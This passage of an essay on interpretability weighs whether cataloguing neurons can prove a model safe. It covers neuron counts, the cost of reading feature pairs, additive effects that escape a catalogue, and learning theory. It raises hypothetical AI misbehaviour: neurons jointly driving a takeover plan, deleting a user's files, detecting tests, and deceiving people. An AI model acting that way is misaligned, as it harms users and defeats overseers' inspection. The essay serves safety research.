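| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed fell as models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the larger Gemma has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still rose substantially. For the model Goodfire tested, the post reports a share of 12% when all active neurons are equally eligible for selection, compared with the 7.8% that Goodfire kept in the selective blocks. The post is a new group's first, and the group asked readers for corrections, so the exact figures may change. If the trend holds, a researcher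 who wants to explain one token fully will have to examine more neurons in each new generation of models, even though each model is sparser than the last.

### Pointed objects and socks

Neel Nanda's objection would apply even to a catalogue that labelled every neuron perfectly. According to Hindustan Times, he worries that a neuron for pointed objects and one for socks could be part of a plan to take over the world when they fire together, though neither label would alarm anybody. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center makes a related objection, that researchers have to explain neurons as parts of larger circuits.

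A catalogue of *n* features has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. For a million features, and a reader who spends one second on each item without sleeping, the totals are:

| Items to read | Number | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Single features | 1 million | 12 days |
| Pairs | about 500 billion | about 16,000 years |
| Groups of three | about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | about 5 billion years |

Most pairs presumably don't matter, because most features have little to do with each other. If each feature strongly affected only 100 later ones, reading all 100 million connections would take about three years. A thousand AI agents could share the work and finish in a little over a day. They would still need 16 years for all the pairs, and even a million agents would need about 5,000 years for the groups of three. These estimates allow one second for each item, which is enough to read a label but not to run an experiment. Someone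 who suspects a model of deceiving people also may not want to rely on similar models to check it.

Real circuits can be sparse enough for this to work. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons to account for a model's choice between "has" and "have", and 200 neurons make 19,900 pairs, or five and a half hours of reading. But they picked the grammatical task first, then looked for the neurons that affected it. A developer who wants to rule out dangers she hasn't thought of has no such task to start from. Based on inneratom-ai's figures, she would face about 98 million pairs if she considered everything the smallest Gemma 3 model does on one token, and 41 billion for the largest.

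She may not need to read the pairs, because a complete catalogue may already include the combinations that the network uses. InceptionV1, for example, has a neuron that detects a wheel and a window together. Similarly, if pointed objects and socks together set off a takeover, some later neuron may have to detect the two together, and the catalogue would list that neuron with a more worrying label.

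That isn't always true, because effects can add up without any neuron detecting the total. Suppose a model can reply to a user or delete her files, and the score for deleting starts 1 point behind. Two unrelated features each add 0.6 to that score. Either one is harmless alone, but together they put deletion ahead by 0.2. No later neuron has to respond to the pair, so the catalogue would contain only two entries with a modest effect on the word "delete". The same thing could happen with a hundred features that add 0.012 each, and nobody would find it by reading the entries in pairs.

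Experiments on factual recall suggest that combinations are common but often readable. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and that these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Someone who read these neurons' labels together could probably guess the subject. This is encouraging, but Nanda worries about the exceptions, and a sample of ordinary facts can't show how rare they are.

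Cammarata concedes that how much combinations matter is an open question. In a passage quoted by Hyperdimensional, he says he now thinks of neurons less as a list of nouns and more as control flow, with each neuron letting some things through a region of the network and keeping others out. If that is right, the same neuron can have very different effects depending on what is passing through, and a label for what activates it leaves those effects out.

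Hilton's estimate of progress is much lower than Cammarata's. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. This could be true even if neurons have one main job 90% of the time, because recognising what a neuron does is different from explaining what the network does with it. The figure also depends heavily on the measure. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one researcher guessed that a well-known account of attention heads that continue repeated sequences might capture less than 1% of what those heads do. The same researcher guessed 10% to 20% when asked how well simple code based on that account would replace the heads.

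### A physics to go with the biology

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a complete description of a network would be of little use, like a map as large as the world. They instead propose *learning mechanics*, a mathematical theory of how training shapes a network. They compare learning mechanics to physics and interpretability to biology, and expect the two fields to help each other.

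Simon and colleagues treat behaviour that recurs across many networks as a guide to what theorists need to explain. Curve detectors are an obvious candidate, since Olah and colleagues found them in several vision networks. A catalogue can list the curve detectors in every network, but a theory should explain why they appear at all, starting from the training photographs, the architecture and the training rule. Researchers know all three exactly, so Simon and colleagues see complexity, rather than hidden information, as the main obstacle.

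Theorists have made most progress with networks that are simple enough to solve. One kind, the *deep linear network*, has several layers of weights but never sets negative values to zero. The smallest version multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. Let *u* be the product of the two weights and *s* the value it should have, which depends on how strongly the training data link the input to the answer. If the weights start out equal and training reduces half the squared error in small steps, then *u* changes at the rate

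$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s - u)$$

Learning is slow while *u* is small, speeds up, and levels off as *u* approaches *s*. Starting from *u* = 0.01, *u* reaches half of *s* at time 1.3 for a strong pattern (*s* = 2), 2.3 for a weaker one (*s* = 1), and 11 for a faint one (*s* = 0.1).

If a network learns all three patterns side by side and training stops at time 5, the first two will be almost fully learned and the third, faint one will be at about 23% of its final strength. A complete catalogue could record all three strengths correctly, but it couldn't show that the third pattern was still growing or when it would finish. The equation can show both, and it also predicts what would happen if the faint pattern were made stronger in the data, so there is no need to train another network to find out.

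Real networks are much harder to solve. This toy network can't even compute the car neuron's rule, because that requires setting negative values to zero. Simon and colleagues admit that theory plays little part in the daily practice of deep learning, but it has had some success. Scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training, already help developers decide how to allocate computing power. Developers can also use rules to carry over some training settings from a small model to a large one. Both are predictions about models that don't exist yet and so have no features to catalogue.

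Lillicrap and Kording objected to treating a network like a gas because its parts aren't interchangeable, as atoms are. The same objection can also be made to the comparison with physics. Simon and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by describing averages and the course of training rather than what a particular network has learned about balloons.

But that choice makes their theory a poor substitute for enumerative safety. They prefer accurate predictions of the average case to guarantees about the worst case, and the developer is worried about the worst case. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that compressing a model into a short explanation loses the edge cases, which are essential for safety. A theory of learning would lose them too. It might predict that networks of a certain size usually learn to recognise when someone is testing them,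 but the developer would still have to look inside her own model to find out whether it does.

A theory could help her judge how complete her catalogue is, which is hard to tell from the catalogue itself. Mendeleev left gaps in his table where the pattern of the elements required something, and chemists later found gallium, which filled one of them. The curve detectors that Gorton found also filled gaps in a known set. Most features don't belong to such regular sets. If a theory could predict how many features of a given rarity a network should learn, cataloguers could estimate how many they had missed. The estimate by Templeton and colleagues is a rough first attempt, but it predicts how large a dictionary has to be to include a rare concept, not how many rare concepts the network has learned.
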